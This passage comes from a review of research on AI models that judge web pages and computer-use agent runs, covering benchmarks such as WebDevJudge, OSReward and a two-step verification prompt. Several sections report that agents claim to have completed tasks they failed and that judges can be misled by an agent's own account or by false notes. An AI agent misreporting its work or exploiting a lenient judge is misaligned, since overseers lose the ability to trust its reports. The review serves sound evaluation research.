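
### Why agreement on pairs also differs

The difference between rankings and single verdicts can't be the whole explanation, because *ArtifactsBench* also reports agreement on pairs. Several engineers scored six models' responses to 280 randomly chosen tasks without seeing the judge's scores, and the judge and the engineers put 90.95% of pairs in the same order.

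Ties account for much of the remaining difference. People labelled 109 of the 654 pairs in *WebDevJudge* as ties, so the judge had three possible answers, whereas the measure in *ArtifactsBench* depends only on which response is better. GPT-4.1, the best judge, agrees with people on 70.3% of all the *WebDevJudge* pairs and on 83.5% when the ties are excluded. These figures imply that it recognised only about 5 of the 109 ties. The scoring rule may partly explain this, since it adds up 13 ratings for each page and declares a tie only if the totals differ by at most one point.

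The pairs in *WebDevJudge* were probably harder too. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored pages one at a time in both studies, but in *WebDevJudge* it put only 57.1% of the untied pairs in the right order. Some of its errors may be ties that it declared where people saw a winner. It was also given only general five-point scales and the opening screenshot. Task-specific checklists raised GPT-4.1's agreement on untied pairs from 69.7% to 74.5% when it graded pages one at a time, but that is still far from 91%.

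I would attribute much of the rest to how the pairs were chosen.

 

*WebDevJudge* kept only pages that ran properly and requests that required a lot of interaction. The models in *ArtifactsBench* ranged from small open ones to the strongest of mid-2025, with average scores from about 26 to 57 out of 100. If the six models in its human study were as varied, many of the pairs were easy to judge.

The human labels also differ. *ArtifactsBench* used the median of the engineers' scores. For *WebDevJudge*, two authors operated both pages and compared them using a rubric that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for each request. They generally put working functions ahead of looks. Before they had rubrics, two annotators agreed with each other on 65% of a sample and with the original WebDev Arena votes on only 53%. With rubrics, they agreed with each other about 90% of the time.

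A judge given one screenshot is at a disadvantage when the labels depend on using the page. GPT-4.1's choices matched the labels on 60.6% of pairs when it was given only screenshots, 69.6% when given only code, and 70.3% when given both, so adding screenshots to the code raised agreement by less than one point. *PerceptUI* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for users, also found low agreement on these pairs for every judge given only images.

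Even careful annotators matched the original votes only 77.4% of the time with ties excluded, so a judge may not be able to get much higher. This makes the 69.1% from Chi and colleagues look better, because their labels were users' votes of the same kind.

The two benchmarks are therefore compatible. Judges of this kind can rank models that differ clearly in quality, but they are much less reliable at choosing between two pages that both work. Excluding ties also narrows the gap between these judges and people. In a small sample, annotators working without rubrics agreed on 91.3% of untied pairs, about eight points above GPT-4.1's figure.

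Li, Zheng and colleagues traced the judges' errors to several causes. Judges often took requirements too literally. In one case the rubric asked for a row of rating stars for "Demonstration", but the page labelled the row "Presentation". People accepted it, but a language model and an agent rejected it, despite an instruction to accept equivalent features. Some judges also favoured a page because of its position in the prompt.

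Letting an agent operate the pages did not solve these problems. The agent graded pages one at a time and reached 60.6% agreement, compared with 65.0% for GPT-4.1 grading the same way with the same rubrics. The agent's errors accumulated because vague or overly specific test plans led to poor tests, and the agent then misread some of the results. Agreement rose slightly, to 66.2%, when a dynamic feature passed if either GPT-4.1 or the agent accepted it.

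### Layout scores and code edits in WebMMU

*WebMMU* (2025), a benchmark of website tasks in four languages, uses GPT-4o to judge two kinds of task. In one, a model turns a sketch of a page into code. The judge sees the sketch and a screenshot of the result, and rates layout, spacing and alignment from 1 to 5. On 100 sampled examples, its ratings had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.39 for layout, 0.33 for spacing and 0.46 for alignment. In the other, a model edits a site's code at a user's request, and experts upheld 91% of the judge's assessments.

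GPT-4o may judge code well and layout badly, since spacing depends on the kind of exact visual detail that judges of generated images also have difficulty with. But the figures alone don't show this, because they measure different things. A correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, while the 91% is how often an expert accepted a verdict. Like plain accuracy, the 91% could be high simply because most of the edits deserved the same verdict. Experts who see a judge's reasons may also be inclined to accept them.

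*WebMMU* attributes the moderate correlations to the subjectivity of the task and still counts them as support for the judge. That would be more convincing with a correlation between two human raters, such as Sani and colleagues reported for generated images. The judge is doing as well as anyone could expect if people also agree with each other at about 0.4, but it is missing most of what they see if they agree at 0.8.

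### ReLook and inherited validation

Many papers collect no human labels for their judge and rely on an earlier study instead. In *ReLook*, for example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write web pages, with scores from Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the reward, and evaluated the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro under the *ArtifactsBench* protocol. They say they inherit that benchmark's evidence of agreement with people because their test tasks come from it. *ReLook* and *ArtifactsBench* have the same two lead authors.

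Repeating a human study for every paper would be wasteful, so a paper can reasonably rely on an earlier study if it uses the same judge, prompt and kind of evidence on similar tasks and outputs. The new claim should also be of the kind the earlier study tested, because a judge that ranks models well may still be unreliable on single outputs.

The evaluation in *ReLook* meets several of these conditions by using a judge that did well in the original study, the official prompts, and tasks from the same benchmark. The 280 tasks in the human study were a random sample, so they can represent the benchmark as a whole. They are weaker evidence about small subsets, such as the 75 simulation tasks *ReLook* reports on separately, because such a sample would contain only about 11 or 12 of those.

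*ReLook* credits both judges with over 90% agreement with experts, but *ArtifactsBench* reports only 71.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the judge that supplied the training reward. The evidence also differed, because during training the judge saw screenshots taken just after the page loaded, one second later and two seconds later. These can reveal an animation, but not what happens after a click.

Training against a judge pushes a model towards whatever that judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake, and the original human study did not cover pages produced that way. Using a different model for the final evaluation helps, but perhaps not much. *ArtifactsBench* found that the two judges rank models very similarly, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

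*ReLook* does include a human comparison, in which five annotators ran pages from a trained model and from the original model on 100 tasks. By majority vote, the trained model's page was better on 50 tasks and worse on 20, with no difference on the other 30. This is good evidence that the training helped, but it doesn't test the judge, or the judge-scored result that the full method beats a simpler form of training with the same kind of reward (27.9 against 24.9 points on 300 tasks). Comparing Gemini's verdicts with those 100 human ones would have checked the judge directly on the new outputs, without further labelling.

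## Accepting failed agent runs, and a two-step prompt that reduces it

Judges of computer agents err mainly by accepting failed runs, a tendency Andrade and colleagues named "agreement bias". Sun and colleagues later tested 27 judges and found about three wrongly accepted runs for every wrongly rejected one.

Accepting a failed run can leave a task undone, because an agent that hears its work is finished has no reason to fix it. A study by Andrade and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, measured this error across many models and prompts and proposed a two-step prompt to reduce it.

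### The runs and the reference verdicts

The study used tasks from three sources. VisualWebArena has 910 web tasks, and OSWorld has 369 tasks in desktop and web applications. The third source, the robot simulator robomimic, supplied one task, in which the robot fits an L-shaped piece into a base and hangs a tool on it. Most of the results come from about 1,300 runs on the first two sources. A web agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 47% of the VisualWebArena tasks, and UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded on 22% of the OSWorld tasks.

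Andrade and colleagues wanted capable agents because the failures of weak ones are easy to spot. An agent that clicks a dead button until it runs out of steps has clearly failed, but the failure is harder to see when an agent ends with a plausible product that costs slightly too much. Their results support this choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge, rejected 63% of the failed runs from two weaker agents but only 47% of those from the stronger one. A judge's failure recall can therefore drop when the agent improves.

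Programmatic checkers, repaired as described earlier, supplied the gold labels. Some of the original checkers had passed agents that did nothing. For example, when a task asked the agent to subscribe to forums that met a description and none did, the checker only confirmed that the agent had added no subscriptions. Andrade and colleagues tested the repaired checkers on the VisualWebArena runs that Lù and colleagues' experts had labelled. The checkers passed 92% of the runs that the experts considered successful, up from 58.2% before the repairs, and none that the experts considered failures.

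The 8% of successes that the checkers missed could make judges look slightly more lenient than they are, because a judge that correctly accepts one of those runs gets marked wrong. If the checkers missed the same share of successes in the new runs, a measured failure recall of 47% would mean a true recall of at most 51%.

The main comparison covers 14 model configurations from four developers, described in the abstract as more than 13 model families. Each judge saw the task and the full sequence of screenshots and actions, then answered "success", "partial success" or "failure", with partial success counted as failure. The judges did not see the agent's reasoning, so most of their errors can't have come from believing the agent's account of the run.

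### How often the judges accepted failures

Every judge recognised successes more reliably than failures. Andrade and colleagues report that, across both sets of tasks, GPT-5, the best judge, rejected 78% of failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash 55% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 34%. On VisualWebArena alone, Flash Lite rejected 26% of failures and accepted 91% of successes, a Youden's J of 0.17. They summarise failure recall as "as low as 50%", but both Flash Lite figures are lower.

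Errors of this size can badly distort benchmark results. On OSWorld, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 97% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. With this judge, an agent that really succeeded 22% of the time would therefore score about 50%, and fewer than half of its accepted runs would be real successes.

The usual ways to get better answers from a model helped only partly. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, in percent:

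| Method | VisualWebArena: success recall | VisualWebArena: failure recall | OSWorld: success recall | OSWorld: failure recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict without written reasoning | 91 | 44 | 97 | 60 |
| Written reasoning first (chain-of-thought) | 90 | 47 | 97 | 63 |
| Chain-of-thought, only two verdicts allowed | 90 | 36 | 99 | 61 |
| Chain-of-thought, majority of eight answers | 92 | 48 | 97 | 62 |
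| Built-in extended reasoning | 90 | 55 | 95 | 73 |
| Extended reasoning, majority of eight answers | 91 | 55 | 95 | 71 |

Chain-of-thought raised failure recall by only 3 points, and the reasoning often justified the wrong verdict. In one task, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with "killer" on the packaging. It searched, added a product to the cart and stopped. The judge wrote that this was the cheapest such deodorant, although the agent had never compared prices.

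Extended reasoning helped more, but the judge still accepted 45% of the failed web runs. Giving the judge a web search tool didn't help, and failure recall on VisualWebArena fell from 47% to 44%.

Removing the "partial success" option lowered failure recall by 11 points on VisualWebArena and by 2 on OSWorld. A judge that is unsure about a run can choose this middle option, which counts as a rejection, but with only two options it tends to accept the run. Offering three options is therefore an easy improvement, though Andrade and colleagues saw no further benefit from finer scales.

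The judges leaned towards high scores across at least 28 scoring templates, including some with reordered criteria or reworded labels. They also rarely chose "uncertain" when a template offered it.

Pan and colleagues' task-specific instructions raised failure recall on VisualWebArena to 53%, but success recall fell to 83%. Youden's J barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.36, so the judge became stricter but no better at telling successes from failures. The comparison puts those instructions at some disadvantage because that prompt includes only the final screenshot.

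### Why voting cannot repair a skewed judge

Majority voting works when a model is usually right and its mistakes are scattered. If a judge has a 70% chance of rejecting a particular failed run, a majority of nine independent answers will reject it about 90% of the time. But voting amplifies whichever answer is more likely. If the judge has only a 30% chance of rejecting another failed run, the same vote will reject it about 10% of the time. Averaged over the two runs, voting makes the judge's verdicts more consistent, but the judge is still right only half the time.

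In 7,280 sampled verdicts on VisualWebArena, the judges were right 91% of the time when the run had succeeded but only 48% of the time when it had failed.

Repeated answers from the same model are also correlated, so extra votes add even less than this calculation suggests. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a study of judges that compare written answers, estimated this correlation at 0.66 to 0.97, depending on the model.

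Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because they may share a bias toward accepting. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on students' programs. Most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote of all 14 rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject, the panel rejected 30.9% of it and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The task involved no images, so over-acceptance is not only a vision problem.

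A veto works better than a majority because it allows for the judge's bias toward accepting runs, but someone has to use human labels to choose the number of votes. Andrade and colleagues tried a similar correction on VisualWebArena. They drew eight verdicts per run and used 605 labelled runs to learn how to convert the share of "success" verdicts into a probability. Failure recall rose from about 40% to 68%, but success recall fell from about 92% to 77%. Asking the judge to rate its confidence on a 10-point scale was much less informative, because 74% of the scores were at the very top.

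### Describing the task before seeing the run

The remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose is called Self-Grounded Verification. It needs no labels or extra training, only a second call to the model:

1. The model receives the task and a screenshot of the starting page. It describes how people usually accomplish such a task, without seeing anything the agent did.
2. The model receives the task again, now with the full run and its own description. It compares them, gives a verdict and writes feedback for the agent.

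Let *q* be the task, *s*₀ the starting screen, *τ* the agent's run and *C* the instructions to the judge. An ordinary judge draws its answer *y* from P(*y* | *q*, *τ*, *C*). The two-step judge first draws a description *k* from P(*k* | *q*, *s*₀, *C*) and then an answer from P(*y* | *q*, *τ*, *C*, *k*). Because *τ* is absent from the first step, the agent's choices can't influence the description.

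In Andrade and colleagues' phone-case example, the agent searches for "iPhone X phone case", adds a case that is not the cheapest to the cart, and declares the task done.

The ordinary judge's reasoning states that the agent searched for a case, found a relevant product and added it to the cart. This is accurate but omits price and opacity, the two requirements that make the task difficult. The judge still labels the run a success and credits the agent with finding the least expensive opaque case.

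In the two-step version, the model first writes that such a task usually involves going to the right category, applying filters and sorting by price. This makes the missing price comparison easier to spot when the model then sees the run. It answers "failure", points out that the agent also hasn't confirmed the case is opaque, and advises sorting the results by price. The agent can then remove the wrong case and look for a cheaper one.

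Separating the steps matters more than the description itself. When the model saw the run first and wrote the description and verdict in a single answer, failure recall on VisualWebArena was 49%, compared with 47% for the ordinary judge. Splitting the same prompt into two calls raised recall to 67%, and a dedicated prompt for the first call raised it to 71%. Andrade and colleagues explain that a model that has seen the run tends to write a description that fits it.

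The description doesn't have to be especially good. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a failure recall of 69% with a description from the weaker Flash Lite model, and 68% with one that had random noise added. Combining descriptions from three model families gave the highest recall, 76%. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents the Universal Verifier for web tasks, which similarly uses a rubric written before the judge sees the run.

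### Better failure detection and some lost successes

The two-step prompt improved failure recall and accuracy for every judge. These are results for half of the configurations, across VisualWebArena and OSWorld, in percent:

| Judge | Success recall | Failure recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 96 → 90 | 34 → 51 | 55 → 65 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96 → 92 | 40 → 65 | 60 → 74 |
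| Llama 4 Maverick | 92 → 89 | 44 → 54 | 60 → 65 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93 → 89 | 51 → 70 | 65 → 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 → 88 | 55 → 76 | 68 → 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 → 87 | 64 → 78 | 74 → 81 |
| GPT-5 | 86 → 85 | 78 → 87 | 81 → 86 |

GPT-4.1 mini gained the most, with increases of 25 points in failure recall and 14 in accuracy. Youden's J rose for all 14 configurations, so the judges became better at distinguishing failed runs from successful ones, not just stricter. GPT-5 gained less than most because it had fewer errors to correct.

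With the two-step prompt, most judges also rejected more successful runs. On VisualWebArena, success recall fell from 90% to 84% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 94% to 84% for GPT-4.1 mini. Whether the prompt is worthwhile depends partly on how often the agent succeeds. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected 24 points more of the failures but accepted 6 points fewer of the successes, so its accuracy would fall if more than 80% of the runs were successful. The agents in the study succeeded far less often than that, but a judge tuned on them might be too strict for a much better agent.

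Some of the successful runs that the two-step judge rejected are debatable. In one, the agent was told to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes and bought the first search result. The checker passed the run, but the judge rejected it because nothing in the run showed that the print was the cheapest. The judge was wrong if only the purchase matters, but its objection is fair if the user also wants good reason to believe the print was the cheapest.

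The first step prompts the judge to describe how people usually do the task, so the judge may penalise an unusual route to a correct result. But some of the ordinary judges' acceptances match the checkers' verdicts only by luck. In one case, an agent named the location of an advertised item without opening the listing. Its answer matched the stored one, so the checker passed it. The ordinary judge passed it too, but its stated reason was that the location was on a product page, which the agent had never visited.

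### Agents that receive the feedback

To find out whether better verdicts help an agent, Andrade and colleagues let the judge intervene during runs. On VisualWebArena it checked the work whenever the agent declared itself finished, and on OSWorld it checked every five steps. If the judge found a problem, the agent received its written feedback and continued. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, and the success rates are averages over three runs:

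| | VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 45% | 22% |
| With the ordinary judge | 46% | 24% |
| With the two-step judge | 54% | 27% |

The ordinary judge made little difference because it accepted many of the failed runs. The two-step judge's gain may be smaller than the table shows. Other tables in the study list the web agent's unaided success rate as 47%, which would reduce the gain from 9 points to 7, and an appendix reports gains of only 5 points on VisualWebArena and 2 on OSWorld. The two-step judge raised token use on VisualWebArena to 2.2 times that of the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for the ordinary judge.

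Wrong rejections did little harm. The two-step judge wrongly rejected a successful result in 7.4% of the VisualWebArena tasks, but the agent then turned the success into a failure in only 0.8% of tasks. In one of those failures, the user would have accepted an answer from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required the cheapest option across both states, and the agent ran out of steps trying to compare them. More often, the agent did some extra checking and returned the same answer, as it did when asked for the engine hours of the newest red boat on a site.

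In Pan and colleagues' preliminary study, by contrast, wrong rejections were the more harmful error. The web agent here could read specific feedback and a record of its earlier thoughts and actions, which may have helped it avoid starting over, though neither study tests that explanation separately.

The judge also helped when the agent read the verdict on its last run, wrote down what to do differently, and tried the task again. After three rounds, correct verdicts from the checkers had raised success by up to 21 points, and the two-step judge's verdicts had raised it by up to 10.4. Progress with the ordinary judge soon levelled off.

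The robot results are much weaker evidence. The robot completed the full task in 12 of 50 attempts (24%) without a judge, 8 of 50 (16%) with the ordinary judge and 16 of 50 (32%) with the two-step judge. With so few attempts, the two-step judge's gain over no judge could easily be chance.

### Where over-acceptance might come from

The experiments show that over-acceptance is common and that a separately written description reduces it, but they don't show what causes over-acceptance. Andrade and colleagues suggest two causes. Training on human feedback may reward answers that please people over true ones. Pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, may also store knowledge in a form that some prompts retrieve more easily than others. For instance, a judge might have learned that it should check prices but fail to retrieve this when evaluating a finished purchase.

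The model can describe the missing check when asked separately, and web search adds little, so it does not seem to lack the knowledge. The two-step results are consistent with a failure to retrieve that knowledge, but they don't show that pretraining causes the problem. There is even less evidence that training on human feedback does, because the study did not compare versions of a model from before and after that training.

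Another explanation is that a judge is swayed by the reasoning or actions it is checking. *SVSR* (2026) trains multimodal models to check their own answers. The models tended to confirm an answer when they checked it by working through the problem again, whereas looking for a contradiction made their verdicts more balanced but less accurate overall. If the same thing happens with agent runs, a description written in advance may work because it gives the judge a starting point that doesn't depend on the run.

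The first version of the study, from July 2025, defined agreement bias as a judge's tendency to favour whatever information is in its context. The published abstract defines it more narrowly, as approving too much of an agent's behaviour. The difference matters when the context falsely claims that the agent failed, because a judge with the first bias would tend to accept the claim, while a judge with the second would tend to approve the run.

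In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. They gave each judge a note saying that an expert had already found the run successful or unsuccessful, whichever contradicted the judge's original verdict. False notes overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success.

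This favours the broader definition, since a judge that was merely biased towards approval should be harder to push towards a verdict of failure. But the comparison includes only runs that the judge had judged correctly, so the failures that were hardest to recognise were already excluded. The remaining failures may have been too obvious for a false note to change the verdict. An expert's claim is also a stronger cue than the agent's actions alone.

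The most direct test of the human-feedback explanation would compare the same model before and after human-feedback training, on the same runs. The earlier version may not follow the answer format, so researchers could compare the probabilities it gives to "success" and "failure". They should measure failure recall with both versions set to the same success recall, because the training might just make the model more likely to answer "success". If the earlier version already mistakes failures for successes as often, human feedback can't be the main cause.

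To test the pretraining explanation, researchers would need to train models on the same facts, with some models seeing each fact expressed in many more ways. If that variety let an ordinary one-step judge do as well as the two-step version, it would support the idea of a retrieval problem that begins in pretraining. An easier experiment would show the judge the run first and then tell it to look for evidence of failure. If this worked as well as the two-step prompt, the judge would not need a description written in advance.

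## Twenty-seven judges tested on computer-use recordings

Andrade and colleagues took their gold labels from repaired scripts. OSReward, a benchmark that Sun, Cheng and colleagues released in July 2026, uses human labels and tests far more judges. It contains 1,019 recordings of agents working on the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. The team gave every recording to 27 VLMs, and each model got the same prompt and evidence.

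### How people labelled the recordings

The team began with about 1,500 instructions, and roughly 800 passed a check by other annotators. One to three agents attempted each instruction. After discarding runs spoiled by crashes or anti-bot pages, the team had 1,128 recordings. Three annotators independently judged each recording and had to write down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the recordings. Senior reviewers examined the other 282, and the team dropped 109 recordings instead of forcing a label on them. That left 440 successes and 579 failures.

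Unanimity on 75% means that a single annotator sided with the majority about 92% of the time. The best judge matched the final labels 89.7% of the time, so it may not be far behind one careful person working alone. The comparison flatters the annotators a little, because each one's vote counts towards the majority. (The team also reports a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa, of 0.797. With two labels and this much disagreement, the ordinary alpha can't exceed about 0.67.)

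The labels follow a few rules, which the judges also receive in their prompt:

- If the instruction asks for an answer, the agent must state it explicitly.
- The agent must find its facts through the environment. A correct answer counts as a failure if the agent seems to have remembered or guessed it.
- A run that a login wall or CAPTCHA blocks for good is a failure, however sensibly the agent behaved.
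- Detours and mistakes don't matter if the agent completes the task in the end.

The agent in Andrade and colleagues' study that correctly named an item's location without opening the listing would probably fail under the second rule. The verdict in OSReward therefore depends partly on how the agent reached its result, which the final screen often can't show. The prompt also includes a warning that the agent's record may wrongly claim success, so if judges accepted too many failures, they did so despite that warning.

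To build a harder test, the team re-examined 373 recordings, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. They corrected 18 labels and kept 284 recordings as OSReward-Hard. About 70% of these are failures, many of which look like completed tasks.

### The results

The 27 judges were:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5
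- Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash
- four Qwen3.5 models and three Qwen3-VL models
- Kimi K2.5, Doubao 2.0 Lite, Intern-S1-Pro and Intern-S2-Preview

Each judge saw the last five screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions at every step. These are results for nine of them, in percent:

| Judge | Full set: accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall | Hard set: accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall |
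|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 91.8 | 87.8 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 | 87.7 | 67.3 | 72.1 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 59.2 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.9 | 95.5 | 79.2 | 54.8 | 83.7 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9 | 73.0 | 92.2 | 63.0 | 30.2 | 77.3 |
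| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 96.8 | 69.0 | 39.4 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 99.8 | 46.3 | 31.1 | 98.8 | 1.5 |
| *Reject everything* | 56.8 | 0 | 100 | 69.7 | 0 | 100 |

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but its lead over GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 on the full set was about two recordings. On the hard set it scored no better than a rule that rejects everything, though it was better at distinguishing successes from failures, with a Youden's J of about 0.4 compared with zero for the rule.

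The percentages imply that Opus 4.8 misjudged 105 recordings, 86 of them in the hard set. It was right on about 97% of the other 735. Because the team chose the hard set for its difficulty, 69.7% is a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on ordinary runs. The hard set is more useful for separating judges that score similarly on easy recordings. Kimi K2.5 trails Opus 4.8 by 4 points on the full set and by 15 on the hard set.

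Sun, Cheng and colleagues report three wrongly accepted failures for every wrongly rejected success. The ratio falls to about two to one for the strongest judges. The recalls they publish for all 27 judges imply a larger overall ratio, about 4.5 to one. Two-thirds of all errors were acceptances of an unfinished task. The team describes this as every judge's most common error, but that can't be true of GPT-5.2, whose recalls imply that it wrongly rejected about 119 successes and wrongly accepted only about 45 failures.

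The judges did worst on Windows recordings and best on Android ones. They caught an agent's planning mistakes more often than its mistakes in reading the screen, probably because bad plans are visible in the agent's written reasoning.

The judges were much worse at grading how well a successful run had gone. Annotators had rated the successful runs for efficiency and for side effects, such as briefly archiving an email the user never mentioned. The best judge, GPT-5.5, scored 63.5% on a balanced measure where giving every run the same rating scores 50%. Judges tended to give the top rating for side effects almost regardless of what the agent had done.

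Results on newer models are scarce. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported new OSReward results in October, but its base models were already among the 27. Newer models may well be better judges. They are also better agents. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. As agents improve, their remaining failures can become harder to spot.

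### Failed runs that the agent reports as finished

Many of the hard failures are false successes, in which the agent reports completing a task it had not finished. In one OSReward recording, the task required a "git status" command that never appeared in the terminal, but the agent's account suggested the work was done. In another, the agent typed a plausible spreadsheet formula and saved the file, although the formula returned zero for data that were plainly not zero. In a third, the agent presented a 2017 documentary as recently popular.

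Agents often claim to have completed tasks that they failed. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on 361 OSWorld tasks. The stronger one, Qwen3.7-Plus, claimed completion 331 times, and 64 of those claims (19%) were false. The weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, claimed completion 214 times, and 118 of those claims (55%) were false. The weaker agent also admitted failure 142 times, but the stronger one never did, so a judge can't rely on it to report any of its failures.

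The pattern also appears in tasks that don't involve operating a screen. In the file-review tasks of *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report.

Sometimes the screenshots of a failed run look right too. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives the examples of an agent that types the correct formula but closes the window before the file is saved, and one whose browser bookmark does not persist. A mistake can also be spread over a long run. In *OS-Omni* (2026), one agent submitted the same bank transfer twice, and another made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and a required booking was missing. Each confirmation page may look fine on its own, so the judge has to compare them.

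### Changing the screenshots and removing the text

To find out what the verdicts depend on, Sun, Cheng and colleagues reran twelve of the judges with one part of the input changed at a time:

| Change | Average effect on accuracy | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Three screenshots instead of five (the last three, or the first and the last two) | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| Agent's reasoning removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
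| Agent's reasoning and actions removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

A separate test varied the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen. Accuracy changed by two or three points, with no trend.

Because there are only two possible verdicts, every flip changes a correct verdict to a wrong one or the reverse. The averages therefore imply that removing all the text changed about 15% of verdicts from correct to wrong and about 8% from wrong to correct. Removing only the reasoning changed about 6.7% from correct to wrong and 4.9% from wrong to correct. Some of these flips are noise, since a judge doesn't always give the same verdict twice on the same recording. Even so, the agent's reasoning seems to have misled the judges nearly as often as it helped them.

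The experiment shows that judges use the agent's own account and, on balance, benefit from it. It doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that judges follow that account far more than the screen, or that this explains their over-acceptance.

The text contains evidence as well as claims, because the action log records what the agent typed and which pages it opened. A judge needs the log to tell whether the agent looked a fact up or guessed it. On the web, the agent's final answer is itself an action, so deleting the actions also deletes the answer the judge is supposed to check. Even a perfect judge would do worse without this information, and the loss was several times larger on the web than on average. Deleting the log removes evidence, which can properly change a verdict. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) separates this from presenting the same evidence differently, which should not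 change the verdict.

The screenshot tests are also limited because they always left the judge at least one screenshot, unlike the image-removal tests that researchers have run on other judges. They show that two extra screenshots add little on average, but not that judges ignore the screen.

The average also hides harder cases. The VeriCUA study found that extra final screenshots improved an ordinary judge's accuracy on OSReward-Hard but changed it only modestly on the full set. OSReward found a similar problem with long OSWorld runs, where the accuracy of eight judges fell from 76% to 57% past 16 steps and the share of failures they accepted rose from 20% to 37%. OSReward attributes this to five final screenshots not being enough to confirm a long task. That explanation is in some tension with the claim that visual input barely matters.

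To test whether the agent's account misleads a judge, researchers must change only the account. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that false reasoning alone made judges accept more failed web runs, though those judges were mostly older than the best ones in OSReward. The effect also depends on the model. In *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026), misleading logs led open Qwen models to accept most near-miss failures, but the GPT and Claude models tested barely changed their verdicts on single clips. Weaker judges may therefore accept the agent's claims without checking them, while the strongest use its text mainly as evidence.

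In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to work without the text, using only screen recordings. It reached 84.7% accuracy on their own test set. That figure isn't comparable with the OSReward scores because the recordings differ.

### More reasoning, more samples and more judges

Longer reasoning helped weak judges more than strong ones. It added 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B but only 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 90.4% at its highest setting, a gain of about 14 recordings out of 1,019.

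When the team let the judges' answers vary randomly and had them judge the same recordings again, 6–9% of verdicts flipped, while accuracy stayed about the same. The flips largely cancel out in a benchmark score, but not in training, where each verdict labels or rewards a single agent run.

Combining different judges helps little because they tend to make the same mistakes. The top judges had a kappa of about 0.71 with one another. Good judges often agree just by being right, so kappa alone doesn't prove that they share errors. If two judges were each right 89.5% of the time and their errors were unrelated, their kappa would be about 0.62, and both would be wrong on about 1% of runs. At that accuracy, a kappa of 0.71 implies that both are wrong on about 3%.

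This overlap in errors removes most of the benefit of voting. If the errors were unrelated, a majority of three such judges would be right about 97% of the time. In practice, a vote of the top three beat the best single judge by only about one point, at several times the cost. Using models from different companies didn't help much either, because judges from different families agreed almost as often as judges from the same family (0.709 against 0.731).

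For 99% of recordings, at least one judge in the OSReward pool was right. Sun, Cheng and colleagues find this encouraging, but it is weak evidence that a cleverer way of combining verdicts would work. A pool of two judges, one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything, would score 100% on this measure, and the OSReward pool includes judges that accept almost everything and at least one that is very strict.

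Searching a recording for more evidence is more promising than judging it repeatedly. In the VeriCUA study, Sun and colleagues ran a simple judge ten times on each recording and gained about one point. Their system writes a list of requirements, then searches the recording for evidence, enlarging parts of screenshots and looking for signs of failure as well as success. If the evidence is inconclusive, it uses an ordinary judge's verdict.

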